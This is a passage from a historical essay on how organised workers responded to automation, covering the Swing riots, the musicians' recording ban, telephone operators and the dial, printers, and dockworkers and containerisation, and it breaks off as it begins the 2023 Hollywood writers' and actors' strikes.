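The government put down the riots with soldiers and a special court, which passed 252 death sentences. Nineteen people were executed, nine of them for breaking machines, and the courts sent more than 200 machine breakers to Australia. Labourers won higher wages in 1830, but the increases did not last long.

According to Horn, however, threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in anything like the same numbers for at least a generation. In a discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred. They left this out of the 2020 article, so the claim deserves less confidence than their results on the causes of the riots.

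If the delay was real, poor and scattered labourers without a union achieved a longer one than the Luddites ever did. The most likely explanation is that farmers gained little from the machine. Under the Poor Laws, England's early welfare system, parishes supported labourers who had no work, and farmers helped to pay for it. A farmer who replaced his threshers might therefore still have to help support them. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, made this argument after the riots. Griffin quotes his opinion that threshing by machine "was by no means a profitable concern". When a machine saves its owner so little, even a modest risk of arson can deter him from using it. A Yorkshire mill owner with shearing frames had far more to gain, and slept in his mill for six weeks to protect them.

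The riots may have affected politics more than farming. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) used the same riot records to study the Great Reform Act of 1832. The Act redrew the constituencies of the House of Commons and gave the vote to more men with property, but not to the farm labourers who had broken the machines. Caprettini and Voth cite Aidt and Franck's work as evidence that the riots helped bring about a period of institutional reform.

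## Musicians, telephone operators and printers, 1920s to 1986

Musicians, telephone operators and printers are a better guide to threatened workers in general than the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who are famous because they fought. In the twentieth century, all three groups faced machines that could do most of their work, but unlike the croppers, they could legally form unions, strike and sign contracts. What they gained ranged from jobs for life to nothing.

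### Musicians and the talking film

In the mid-1920s about 20,000 musicians in the United States made a living accompanying silent films. *The Jazz Singer* made sound film a commercial success in October 1927, and most of the theatre jobs disappeared within about five years. The musicians had a strong union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), but a strike was no threat to a theatre that had installed loudspeakers.

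The union appealed to the audience instead. Around 1930 its Music Defense League spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, many with drawings of a robot musician, and asked readers to sign a coupon in support of live music. Many did, but they kept buying tickets to talking films, and even people who missed the orchestra had little reason to do more.

One advertisement carried the complaint that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres. The studios needed those players for every new score, which gave the union leverage, but it did not order them to stop recording.

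### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

By 1942 records were replacing live bands on the radio, and jukeboxes were replacing them in bars. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of its members, according to *The Silence Was Deafening*, an account from the union's New York branch, Local 802. On 1 August he barred all members from making records. They could still play live, including on the radio, so most of them lost no income.

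The record companies sold old recordings and made new ones with unaccompanied singers, who did not belong to the union, but they could not go on indefinitely without new instrumental music. Decca settled in September 1943 and could then record songs that its larger rivals could not. RCA and Columbia held out until 11 November 1944, and Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that RCA Victor was recording again by 1:43 the next afternoon. Even a wartime president had failed to end the ban sooner, as Leiter (1953) noted in the chapter title "Roosevelt Couldn't End That One" in *The Musicians and Petrillo*.

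Under the settlement, each company paid the union a fee on every record it sold, starting at a quarter of a cent and rising with the record's price. More than 600 labels signed, according to Defrancesco (2022), and the union used the money to pay musicians to give free public concerts. At the lowest rate, sales of 100 million records would have raised $250,000, or less than $2 for each of the union's roughly 136,000 members. A fee that small gave nobody a reason to make fewer records, so the settlement was a buyout rather than a restraint on recording.

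The musicians who had made the records got none of the fee. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo their enemy and estimates that they lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban. The union had used the bargaining power of a few recording musicians to help the many who never recorded. The 2023 Hollywood contracts instead pay the performer whom a studio copies.

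The public also disliked the ban, with more than 70% against it in a 1942 Gallup poll. Congress later passed two laws that weakened the union. The Lea Act of 1946 made it a crime to force broadcasters to hire more musicians than they needed. The broader Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 prohibited most payments from employers to unions. It made an exception for trust funds, but only if they benefited the employer's own workers and the employer shared control. The AFM's fund met neither condition, because the union ran it alone and most of the people it paid had never worked for a record company.

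The levy therefore stopped when the contracts ran out at the end of 1947. Petrillo called a second recording ban, which lasted for most of 1948. The musicians kept the levy, but the money went into a new fund controlled by an independent trustee instead of the union. In the 1950s recording musicians in Los Angeles rebelled because the union kept directing payments for their work into the fund, and in 1958 many of them joined a rival union. From the 1960s part of the companies' payments went to the musicians who played on the recordings. The fund paid for free concerts for decades, though its income shrank as record sales fell.

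### What the telephone dial did to operators

In 1920 the American telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators, most of them young women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own local calls with a rotary dial. In 1917 AT&T, which dominated the industry, began recommending that its regional companies use it in large cities. Sixty percent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1940.

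Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the women. Their method depends on the fact that the regional companies converted one city at a time, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so only in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changes from company records and local newspapers. They then compared 261 smaller cities that had changed by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not. In simplified form, they estimated

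Y = β × (1 once the city has dial, otherwise 0) + city effect + year effect + controls

where Y is an outcome such as the share of young women who worked as operators. The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes that happened everywhere. If the cities would otherwise have followed similar paths, β is the effect of the dial.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city changed over to the dial. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, argues that the study made this result look too robust. Operator jobs had already been growing faster in the cities that were about to change. The study adjusted for each city's population in the same census year, which hid some of that difference because a growing city has both more people and more operators. Comparisons of the two groups of cities before any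 of them changed should give figures close to zero. The study's adjustment gives −0.13 and −0.06, but adjusting for population and female employment in 1910 gives −0.31 and −0.20, almost the same as no adjustment. The conclusion that jobs fell now holds only if the cities' trends differed after the change by no more than 0.7 times their largest difference before it, compared with 2.15 times in the original. The correction is fair, but if the faster growth would have continued without the dial, the true loss was larger than the estimate.

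Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted online to trace women whose surnames had changed when they married. This let them follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compare them with working neighbours of similar age and background. In cities that had changed to dial, women who had been operators were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, about 10% more had moved to a lower-paid occupation than would have without the change.

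The effect on the next cohort of young women was much milder. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 points, but more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and the estimated share with any job barely changed (+0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43). The best estimate is therefore that they found other work, but the 95% range, from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, includes a loss as large as the whole fall in operator jobs.

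### Why the operators did not stop it

In April 1919 telephone operators went on strike, shut down service across New England, and won higher pay and the right to organize. According to Mass Moments, a history site, the strike convinced the company to depend less on operators and so led to the dial. The strike cannot have been the original reason, because AT&T's engineers had recommended dial equipment two years earlier, but it may have made some difference. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with unionized operators were about 9 percentage points more likely to have the dial by 1940, after adjusting for size and other characteristics. City size explained nearly ten times as much, and the link with unions disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

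The union knew about the machine, but in January 1921 its journal assured members that they would be needed for at least another generation, as Through the Hourglass' *I'd Like to Place a Call* (2018) recounts. This was a reasonable forecast for the occupation as a whole. The number of calls grew so fast that the number of operators rose to about 182,000 in 1930, although almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then.

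In 1923 the New England operators struck again and lost. Solidarities' *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), a review of four histories, describes this as a strike against the dial. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923), an openly partisan article in a communist newspaper, instead lists demands for a seven-hour day and $5 more a week. The two accounts are compatible, because the union had proposed shorter hours to share out the remaining work if it could not stop the dial. But neither the shorter day nor the raise would have kept the dial out of any exchange.

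The union was also divided. Its national leader had revoked the Boston local's charter, and many Boston operators stayed at work. The company brought in strikebreakers and refused to negotiate. It also refused when the strikers offered to return without gains if all of them got their jobs back. Simons suspected that the company wanted to destroy the union before the dial arrived, so that nobody could ask for money to support the operators while they trained for another trade. Such a payment would have been a buyout. After 1923 there was no independent union to negotiate one, and AT&T set up company unions instead.

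More basically, resistance was weak because few operators expected to keep the job for long. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and a change to dial took two or three years to prepare. If every operator had a 40% chance of leaving each year, only 22% of those at work when preparations began would still be there three years later. The true share was probably higher, because long-serving operators left less often, but the women who stood to lose a career were still a minority in most exchanges. Most of the others who lost out were girls still at school, who could not realistically join an operators' union because they had never held the job.

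The dial took until 1978 to reach every AT&T exchange, even though workers did almost nothing to stop it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay mostly to cost and organization. Manual switching became very complicated as a city's network grew, so the machines paid off in large markets long before small ones. AT&T also had to adapt much of its business to them.

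### New York's printers sell their consent

Newspaper printers had leverage that the telephone operators lacked, because a newspaper cannot sell a missed edition later. In the winter of 1962–63, New York's typographical union, Local 6, shut down seven newspapers for 114 days. Sherman (2012), in *The Long Goodbye*, writes that the strike helped put four of them out of business and that technology was the underlying issue.

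A few years later the *New York Post* bought a computer that could prepare more than 2,000 lines of type an hour, in theory ten times as many as a skilled operator could set on the Linotype, the machine then in use. Time's *Newspapers* reported that the printers, members of Local 6, refused to run it without a share of the savings. They wanted half of the savings in wages. According to Time's *Unions*, the publisher of the struggling paper said it could not afford to pay and gave up the machine. In this period the union also won a contractual right to veto automation.

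On 29 July 1974 the union gave up that veto in exchange for job security. *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other papers gained the right to automate typesetting and effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the last issue of the *Times* set by Linotype to 2 July 1978, almost four years later. The guarantee covered existing workers but not their successors, so the publishers saved money gradually as printers retired and the trade died out.

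A lifetime job guarantee protected printers only if their employer honoured it. The typographers' national union later merged into the Communications Workers of America, which reported that about 90 Detroit printers still had lifetime guarantees after a strike in the city ended in 1997. Their newspapers offered them $70,000 each to retire early. But many of the strikers had been locked out for years, and the remaining ones returned to work only after the federal labour board ordered it.

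### Wapping

Unions were at least as strong at London's national newspapers, around Fleet Street. Rupert Murdoch's company News International, which owned *The Times*, *The Sun* and two Sunday papers, secretly equipped a new printing plant at Wapping, a few miles to the east. On 24 January 1986 about 5,500 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. Members of the electricians' union ran the presses at the new plant, according to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*. According to *The Wapping Dispute*, published by the TUC, the federation of British unions, the new workforce of 670 printers did work that had taken 6,800 people in Fleet Street.

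Oatridge's *Wapping Times* reports that the company did not lose a day's production. In the earlier model's terms, D had fallen to almost nothing. The strikers could only try to keep the papers from leaving the plant or persuade other workers not to handle them. Mass pickets met riot police, who made 1,262 arrests. Recent laws had also made it illegal to strike or picket in support of workers at other firms. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the unions gave up in February 1987, after 54 weeks, because the company was threatening court action that could have cost them their assets. A speaker at a seminar summarized by History & Policy (2011) emphasized that the union leaders had sought a settlement throughout. Murdoch was in no hurry, since he was already printing his newspapers with about a tenth of the staff.

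### Leverage, timing and bypass

| Workers | What they could stop | How the employer got round them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre musicians, around 1930 | Nothing, once a theatre had sound | Music recorded in Hollywood | Defeated |
| Recording musicians, 1942–44 | New instrumental records | Old records and unaccompanied singers, for a time | Bought out with a levy |
| New England operators, 1923 | Much of the region's telephone service | Strikebreakers, then the dial | Defeated |
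| New York printers, 1974 | Most of the city's daily papers | No complete substitute | Bought out with lifetime jobs |
| London printers, 1986–87 | Almost nothing after the move | A new plant and new staff | Defeated |

The musicians provide the clearest comparison because the same union fought recorded music twice. In 1930 it relied on the sympathy of cinema audiences, and in 1942 it withdrew the players the record companies needed. Recorded music still required a small number of musicians, and the union did much better once it was willing to withhold their labor.

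Timing explains most of the difference between New York and London. New York's publishers negotiated while they still needed the printers to get the next day's paper out. Murdoch arranged to print without them before the dispute began, and he had British law on his side. A company that can prepare in secret has good reason to do so, and the union may not learn that it has lost its leverage until it strikes. The telephone operators, by contrast, had the most leverage in 1919, when the dial threatened few of them, and they used it to win better pay and conditions.

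Only the New York printers clearly delayed a machine. The *Post* had a typesetting computer in the mid-1960s, but the city's largest papers waited about another decade. Newspapers in other American cities were already setting type by computer during that time. The delay gave many printers ten more years in their trade, but the 1962–63 strike had also helped close four of the newspapers that employed them.

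## Dockworkers and the shipping container, 1956 to 1989

In 1960, fourteen years before New York's printers gave up their veto, longshoremen on the Pacific coast of the United States made a similar deal. Longshoremen, called dockers in Britain, load and unload ships. Their union let employers bring in labour-saving machines in return for a fund of $29 million. The most important of these turned out to be the shipping container, a steel box the size of a truck trailer's load space. On 26 April 1956, the trucking businessman Malcom McLean had sent 58 of them from Newark, New Jersey, to Houston on the deck of a converted tanker. Within twenty years, containers carried most general cargo through the big American ports. Dock unions in the United States and Britain responded to them very differently.

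### From sacks to boxes

Before the container, most manufactured goods and packaged foods travelled as break-bulk cargo, in separate sacks, crates, barrels and bales. Longshoremen stacked the pieces on a pallet or in a sling, a winch lifted the load into the ship, and a gang in the hold unloaded it and stowed each piece by hand. They had to pack the cargo tightly because it could endanger the ship if it shifted at sea. At the next port, another gang reversed the process. Weir explains in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (2012) that longshoremen worked in pairs because most pieces were too heavy for one man. A partner could also spot dangers, in an industry with more accidents than any except hard-coal mining.

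A container removes most of this work. The sender packs it at a factory or warehouse, and a crane lifts it onto the ship with the goods still inside. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* reports that containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, or by 92%. Ships also spent less time in port, with stays falling from a week to a day in some cases, according to an account quoted by Air Freight News.

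Some ports had already lost work to other methods. Unloading a shipload of raw sugar took 6,650 hours when it came in sacks. After ships began carrying it loose in 1942, unloading took only 1,000 hours. A longshoreman from Hilo, Hawaii, told Weir that bulk sugar ships had reduced his port's workforce from 370 to 35. He was in the first group to go, in 1958, and got $850 to move his family to the mainland.

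### Why a port was a chokepoint

A ship earns nothing while it waits in port, but its owner still has to pay for the crew, the berth and the loan used to buy it. Cargo cannot leave by another route if every port on the coast is closed, and some of it rots. Longshoremen could therefore do a lot of damage in a few days, and much of the lost time could not be made up.

The Pacific union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had two further advantages that grew out of a 1934 strike. It bargained for the whole coast at once, so a shipping line could not escape a dispute in Oakland by sailing to Seattle. It also elected the hiring-hall dispatchers, who assigned men to ships, so employers could not keep favourites or quietly train a replacement crew.

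The men used this power to win rules about how they worked. No sling could carry more than 2,100 pounds. A foreman who wanted to fire one man had to fire the whole gang, which went to another job the next day. Each hold had eight men even when four would do, and Carlsson writes in *Mechanization on the Waterfront* that four worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. By the early 1950s, the union had agreed to discourage this practice.

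Longshoremen at one port had much less power when they acted without the rest of the coast. When longshoremen in Los Angeles resisted the 1960 agreement, employers sent the ships to other Californian ports and trucked the cargo from there. According to Weir, union members in San Diego, Port Hueneme and San Francisco unloaded those ships without knowing about the dispute.

### The agreement of 18 October 1960

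The two sides began with a trial. In 1959 the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, put $1.5 million into a fund in exchange for a year's permission to introduce labour-saving devices. The union agreed to nothing else, such as smaller gangs, until they had settled a permanent price. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) contains the full bargain, which ran until July 1966. It changed three main work rules:

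| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | At most 2,100 pounds | The old limit for hand-built loads handled in the old way; otherwise whatever is safe and practical |
| Multiple handling | Longshoremen unpacked a loaded pallet on the pier and repacked it | Loaded pallets go directly between truck and ship |
| Men in the hold | Eight | Four, plus two to unload by hand or four to load by hand |

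Weir writes that the union lost even the load limit. The agreement kept the limit for some work but counted any use of machinery to move or stow cargo as a change that allowed heavier loads. An employer could therefore remove the limit by bringing in a forklift.

The agreement prohibited "speed-up" but defined it narrowly, as an onerous workload on an individual worker, so higher output from machines or from dropping work rules did not count. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number while the dispute went to arbitration. Everyone had to keep working in the meantime unless there was a real danger, and the union promised that "health and safety will not be used as a gimmick". Employers could withhold up to $13,650 of their payments for each day of a forbidden stoppage. The union had thus sold its work rules and much of its power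 to stop work between contracts.

In return the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes how the money was to be used. A longshoreman with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, or he could retire at 62 and draw the same sum at $220 a month for three years. If the union and the employers decided to make early retirement compulsory, he would get another $100 a month. The fund also paid death and disability benefits.

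At least $11 million was for guaranteed earnings. The guarantee applied when the average longshoreman in a port worked fewer than 140 hours in four weeks, or 35 hours a week. The fund then paid for the missing hours at $2.857 each. If the average fell to 120 hours, each eligible man would get about $57. The guarantee covered only hours lost to machines or new work practices, not to bad trade. If the fund ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion.

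The promise of no layoffs may have been worth more than any of these payments. Employers could not use automation as a reason to dismiss fully registered men, so the regular workforce would shrink only as people retired, died or left. The guarantee, the retirement money and the protection against layoffs covered only fully registered men.

### Who captured the savings

Carlsson estimates, without giving a source, that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. If the estimate is right, the fund paid workers less than 15 cents for every dollar the industry saved.

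It is possible to check this estimate against the employers' own records, which Keesling (1979) uses in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*. In 1960 it took 1.195 hours of longshore work to move a ton of cargo. If productivity had stayed at that level, the later tonnage would have needed many more hours, so the saving in any year is

(1.195 × tons − hours worked) × labour cost per hour

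In 1965 longshoremen moved 26.7 million tons in 24.4 million hours, at $5.31 an hour. At the 1960 rate they would have needed 31.9 million hours, so the employers saved about $40 million. Savings from 1961 to the middle of 1966 total roughly $130 million. That excludes the value of getting ships back to sea sooner, which Time's *Labor* put at up to $2,500 a day in dock charges. A total of $200 million is therefore plausible, although some of the improvement would probably have happened without the agreement.

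In terms of the earlier model, S was between $130 million and $200 million, and the workers settled for $29 million. Such a low price suggests that the union either expected its members to lose little or doubted it could get more by holding out. Its members did lose little at first. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still had $13 million when the agreement ended, more than the employers had set aside for the wage guarantee. The union voted to share it out among 10,000 full-time men at $1,200 each.

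But the workers gained from raises as well as from the fund. Labour cost per hour rose by 29% between 1960 and 1965, while consumer prices rose by about 6%. As a result, the labour cost of moving a ton fell only from $4.94 to $4.85. The $130 million is a saving only if the employers would have had to grant those raises anyway. If they granted the raises in exchange for the new methods, the longshoremen received most of the early gain as wages.

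That changed when containers arrived in large numbers. By 1977 it took 0.213 hours to move a ton, and the labour cost per ton had fallen to $3.31 even though consumer prices had roughly doubled since 1960. Longshoremen handled almost three times as much cargo in half the hours. The total cost of their labour rose from $98 million to $187 million, about the same after inflation. As a group they kept their real income and worked far less, and nearly all the gain from the extra cargo went to shipping companies and their customers.

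Keesling estimates the total labour saving since 1960 at $4.1 billion. This figure exaggerates the actual gain because it rests on the assumption that people would have shipped just as much cargo by the old methods.

### Bridges and his critics

Harry Bridges, the union's Australian-born president, was an unlikely person to sell the rules won in the 1934 strike. He had led that strike, and the government had spent years trying to deport him as a communist. A 1957 union study concluded that the union could accept labour-saving machinery and still protect its members. Bridges and his colleagues believed that obstructing machines port by port would eventually lead to a showdown. Keesling adds that trucks and railways were already taking coastal cargo from ships, and that the union feared the government would impose something worse.

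The union was also isolated. The main federation of industrial unions had expelled it in 1950 for alleged communist control, and FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* argues that this made its leaders friendlier to employers. Many members were nearing retirement and wanted better pensions. Union leaders told them that automation would soon take away their bargaining power, so they should make a deal while they could still get good terms.

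Bridges seems to have wanted the machines. In 1963 the union complained that employers were getting more work out of the men without buying equipment, and it demanded forklifts and faster mechanization. The employers resisted. Men who have to move heavier loads have good reason to want a machine, especially if they cannot be laid off when it comes.

More than a third of the members voted against the 1960 agreement. One of them, the longshoreman and writer Eric Hoffer, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. Others wrote "Bridges loads" on the walls of piers and warehouses as the slings got heavier. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, cites a union bulletin that reported that the accident rate was 20% higher in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. The increase fits the complaints about heavier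 loads, though a single year is not much evidence. Defenders replied in Dissent's *The West Coast Longshore Contract* that critics listed the plan's faults and left out its benefits.

In 1959, while negotiations were under way, the union and the employers began to register a second class of longshoremen, the "B" men. They were permanent workers who paid union dues but could not join the union, so they had no vote, though they had the best reason to object. Full members, the "A" men, chose their jobs first, which usually left the B men with the heavy work deep in the hold.

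Weir argues that this also protected the employers. A few men in the hold could stop a whole ship, and most of the people working there could now lose their jobs for a minor offence. In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco docks. Weir was one of them, so he is not a neutral witness, but the case is well documented. More than 80% of the 82 were black, and Lim, a historian of the San Francisco docks, reports that their legal battle with the union and the employers lasted seventeen years.

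The next agreement, in 1966, dropped the wage guarantee and raised the retirement payment to about $13,000. The employers paid $34.5 million over five years. This time 42% of the members voted no, and the agreement lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It won a majority in San Francisco, where retired members could vote even though they would never work under the new contract.

### The strike of 1971 and 1972

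Containers were still a small part of the trade when the union sold its work rules. By the late 1960s they were quickly replacing break-bulk cargo, and two problems that had seemed minor became urgent.

Clause 9.43 of the 1966 contract let employers hire "steady men", skilled workers who reported to the same company every day and never went through the hiring hall. Union officials had said there would be only a handful in each port, but employers wanted them for the new container cranes. Every steady job left less work for the hall to share out and reduced the union's control over who ran the cranes, the most important machines on the dock.

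The other problem was who packed the containers. Those filled at a factory by a single sender provided little work for longshoremen, but many held small loads from several senders that had to be combined. Warehouses away from the docks did this with cheaper labour, often members of another union, the Teamsters. Longshoremen regarded it as the same work they had done on the docks.

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen closed all 56 ports on the West Coast. After 100 days President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft–Hartley Act that sent them back to work for 80 days. During that time they rejected the employers' last offer by 10,072 votes to 746, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972). They resumed the strike in January, and it ended in February after a total of 134 days off the job.

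The new contract guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, and capped the employers' spending on this guarantee at $5.2 million a year. Employers also had to pay $1 a ton for containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port by anyone other than longshoremen. Clause 9.43 survived, although an arbitrator later limited how many days a month a company could use the same man.

Much of this did not last the year. The federal Pay Board, which Nixon had created to control inflation, cut the first year's raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. The employers had offered 50 cents three days before the strike. The men did not get the other 30 cents until 1974. In May 1972 a federal judge ruled against the container charge and the new packing rules, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974). The union and the employers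 went back to their older packing clauses, and in June another ruling struck those down.

Carlsson concludes that the final agreement differed little from the employers' initial offer. That is fair for the A men, whose guarantee was only an hour a week better than the one offered in June 1971. The B men gained more over that offer, which had included no guarantee for them.

### Royalties and guaranteed income on the East Coast

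The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represented dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and had, according to City Journal, a long tradition of resisting change. In New York it insisted on gangs of about 20 men, even on container ships that needed far fewer. In 1958 its members refused to handle containers packed by non-members. In 1959, however, the union agreed to let employers use containers freely in return for a royalty, which arbitrators set in 1960 at $1 a ton on ships built for containers and less on other ships.

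The royalty rose with every ton, as the musicians' levy did with every record, whereas the Pacific fund was a fixed sum agreed before anyone knew how much cargo containers would carry. A union that underestimated how widely a machine would be used would lose much less under a royalty, because its income would grow with that use.

The ILA was slower to accept smaller gangs than the ILWU was. After a strike in early 1965, New York's employers won the right to cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 in stages. In exchange, they guaranteed regular longshoremen 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. After another long strike, they raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours for every week of the year. Judge Friendly wrote in *New York Shipping Association, Inc* (1974) that in the 1968 deal the union "acceded to mechanization in exchange for extensive fringe benefits".

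New York's guarantee supported thousands of men whose work had disappeared, whereas a boom had made the Pacific guarantee of 1960 almost unnecessary. Many of the New York men reported to a hiring centre in the morning and went home with a day's pay. Employers covered the cost with a charge on cargo, which made New York more expensive than ports with smaller obligations and gave shippers a reason to avoid it.

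The union also tried to keep the work of packing containers. Under its Rules on Containers, ILA members had to pack and unpack any container that held mixed loads if the work took place within 50 miles of a port. If somebody else had packed such a container, longshoremen could empty and repack it, and a shipping line that broke the rules had to pay a penalty.

The rules spent more than a decade in court. American labour law lets a union protect its members' traditional work but generally not take over somebody else's. The National Labor Relations Board decided that packing at inland warehouses belonged to the people who worked there. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the board to consider instead what longshoremen had done before the container changed their job, and in 1985 it upheld the rules. By then opponents had also challenged them under shipping law. The Federal Maritime Commission found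 in 1987 that the rules discriminated unfairly between shippers, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The ILA lost the work despite its victory at the Supreme Court.

About 45,000 ILA members went on strike in October 1971, an estimate based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 60,000 for both coasts. New York had roughly 30,000 longshoremen in the mid-1950s and fewer than 10,000 by the late 1980s. The union was still strong enough to close its ports again in 2024, partly over automated cranes.

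### Britain's dock labour scheme

British dockers, unlike the members of either American union, had job protection in law. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947, which covered most of the large ports, only registered dockers could do dock work. Unions held half the seats on the boards that controlled the register, and an employer could not dismiss a docker without a board's consent. Until 1967 many dockers still had to look for work twice a day, but after that each had a permanent employer.

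British dockers had enough power to stop container work at one port, Tilbury, east of London. In 1968 they refused to work new container berths there until they had an agreement on pay and staffing. The ban lasted about two years. A shipping line that had planned to use Tilbury for its Australian service went to ports on the Continent instead.

Other traffic moved to Felixstowe, a Suffolk harbour left out of the scheme in 1947 because it was too small. Its dockers belonged to the same union as London's, but its owners could hire and organize work much more freely. Felixstowe opened a container terminal in 1967 and became Britain's largest container port.

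As in America, the biggest confrontation was over who packed the containers. In 1972 British dockers picketed inland depots where other workers packed containers for lower pay. When the dockers ignored a court order to stop, the court sent five of them to Pentonville prison in London. Tens of thousands of workers walked out in protest, and the court released the men after five days. Two days later the country's 42,000 registered dockers began a national strike.

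The strike lasted about three weeks. It ended with severance pay of up to £4,000 for dockers who chose to leave and something close to a job for life for those who stayed. If a dock company closed, the other employers in the port had to take on its dockers. Each closure left the remaining companies with more men than they needed, which raised their costs and gave customers another reason to use Felixstowe.

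The union asked the government to extend the scheme. In 1976 a Labour government proposed to include cargo work within five miles of the docks. Parliament reduced the distance to half a mile, and the extension never took effect.

In April 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that it would abolish the scheme and offered dockers who lost their jobs up to £35,000. A national strike in July collapsed within weeks. Felixstowe and other ports outside the scheme kept working, so registered dockers could no longer close the country's ports by striking. The register had shrunk from about 80,000 men in the late 1940s to 9,400, and most of the 9,400 had left within three years.

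### Delay, influence and price

| Workforce | Before | After | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Pacific coast | 16,428 (1958) | 11,401 (1975) | 2% |
| Port of New York | about 30,000 (mid-1950s) | under 10,000 (late 1980s) | more than 3% |
| British ports in the scheme | about 80,000 (late 1940s) | 9,400 (1989) | 5% |

The Pacific figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) and include clerks and foremen. The periods compared differ, and containers were not the only cause of the losses. Pallets, bulk ships and trucks that drove onto ferries also reduced dock work, and Britain's trade was moving from the Atlantic ports towards Europe. Even so, the workers with the strongest legal protection had the steepest decline, while the Pacific coast had the mildest, partly because its trade was growing fast.

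American unions do not appear to have delayed the container by much. Matson, a Pacific shipping line, was already carrying containers to Hawaii in 1958, two years before the agreement. Containers did not take over most of the trade until about a decade later, long after the union had consented, because they required new ships, new cranes and standard sizes. New York's dispute over the first containers lasted about a year. Tilbury's ban caused the clearest delay, but it affected only one port, and the cargo went elsewhere.

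The unions had more influence over who did the remaining work and how quickly the old jobs disappeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* notes that Bridges wanted every remaining job to stay in the union. The Pacific union largely achieved this on the docks, but the courts stopped both American unions from claiming container work inland. Most regular A men could accept the machines without losing their livelihoods, because the workforce shrank through retirement and at the expense of B men and people who were never hired. Other unions still admire the bargain. IBEW Local 1245's *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017) recommends it to electrical workers as an example of how to protect their jobs.

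Mostly, though, the unions accepted the container in return for a fund, a royalty, guaranteed pay or severance. None of these payments was large enough to make break-bulk shipping competitive again. They had more effect on where containers went, because shippers could choose a cheaper port if there was one. Britain's dockers lost their leverage this way, while the Pacific union kept most of its leverage by bargaining for the entire coast. Fewer men now handled far more cargo, with cranes and ships that were much more expensive to leave idle, so each remaining longshoreman could do more damage by stopping work than before the container.

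## The 2023 writers' and actors' strikes

Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 over two contracts that covered most scripted film and television made by the big American studios. Like the Pacific longshoremen, they bargained with a whole industry, so a strike closed every major studio at once. But the longshoremen had been paid to accept machines that already worked, while the writers and actors wanted limits on a technology that could not yet do most of their jobs.

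### One contract for a whole industry

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) had about 11,500 members. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had about 160,000, including broadcasters, DJs and others who do not act. Both unions negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents Amazon, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony, Warner Bros. Discovery and others.

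Each union signs its own contract with the AMPTP, usually for three years. The contract sets minimum pay and conditions, and members in demand can negotiate better terms. Union members may not work for companies that have not signed, so a studio that wants experienced writers and actors has to accept the minimums. This also keeps the studios from undercutting one another, a problem the Nottingham hosiers of 1811 never managed to prevent.

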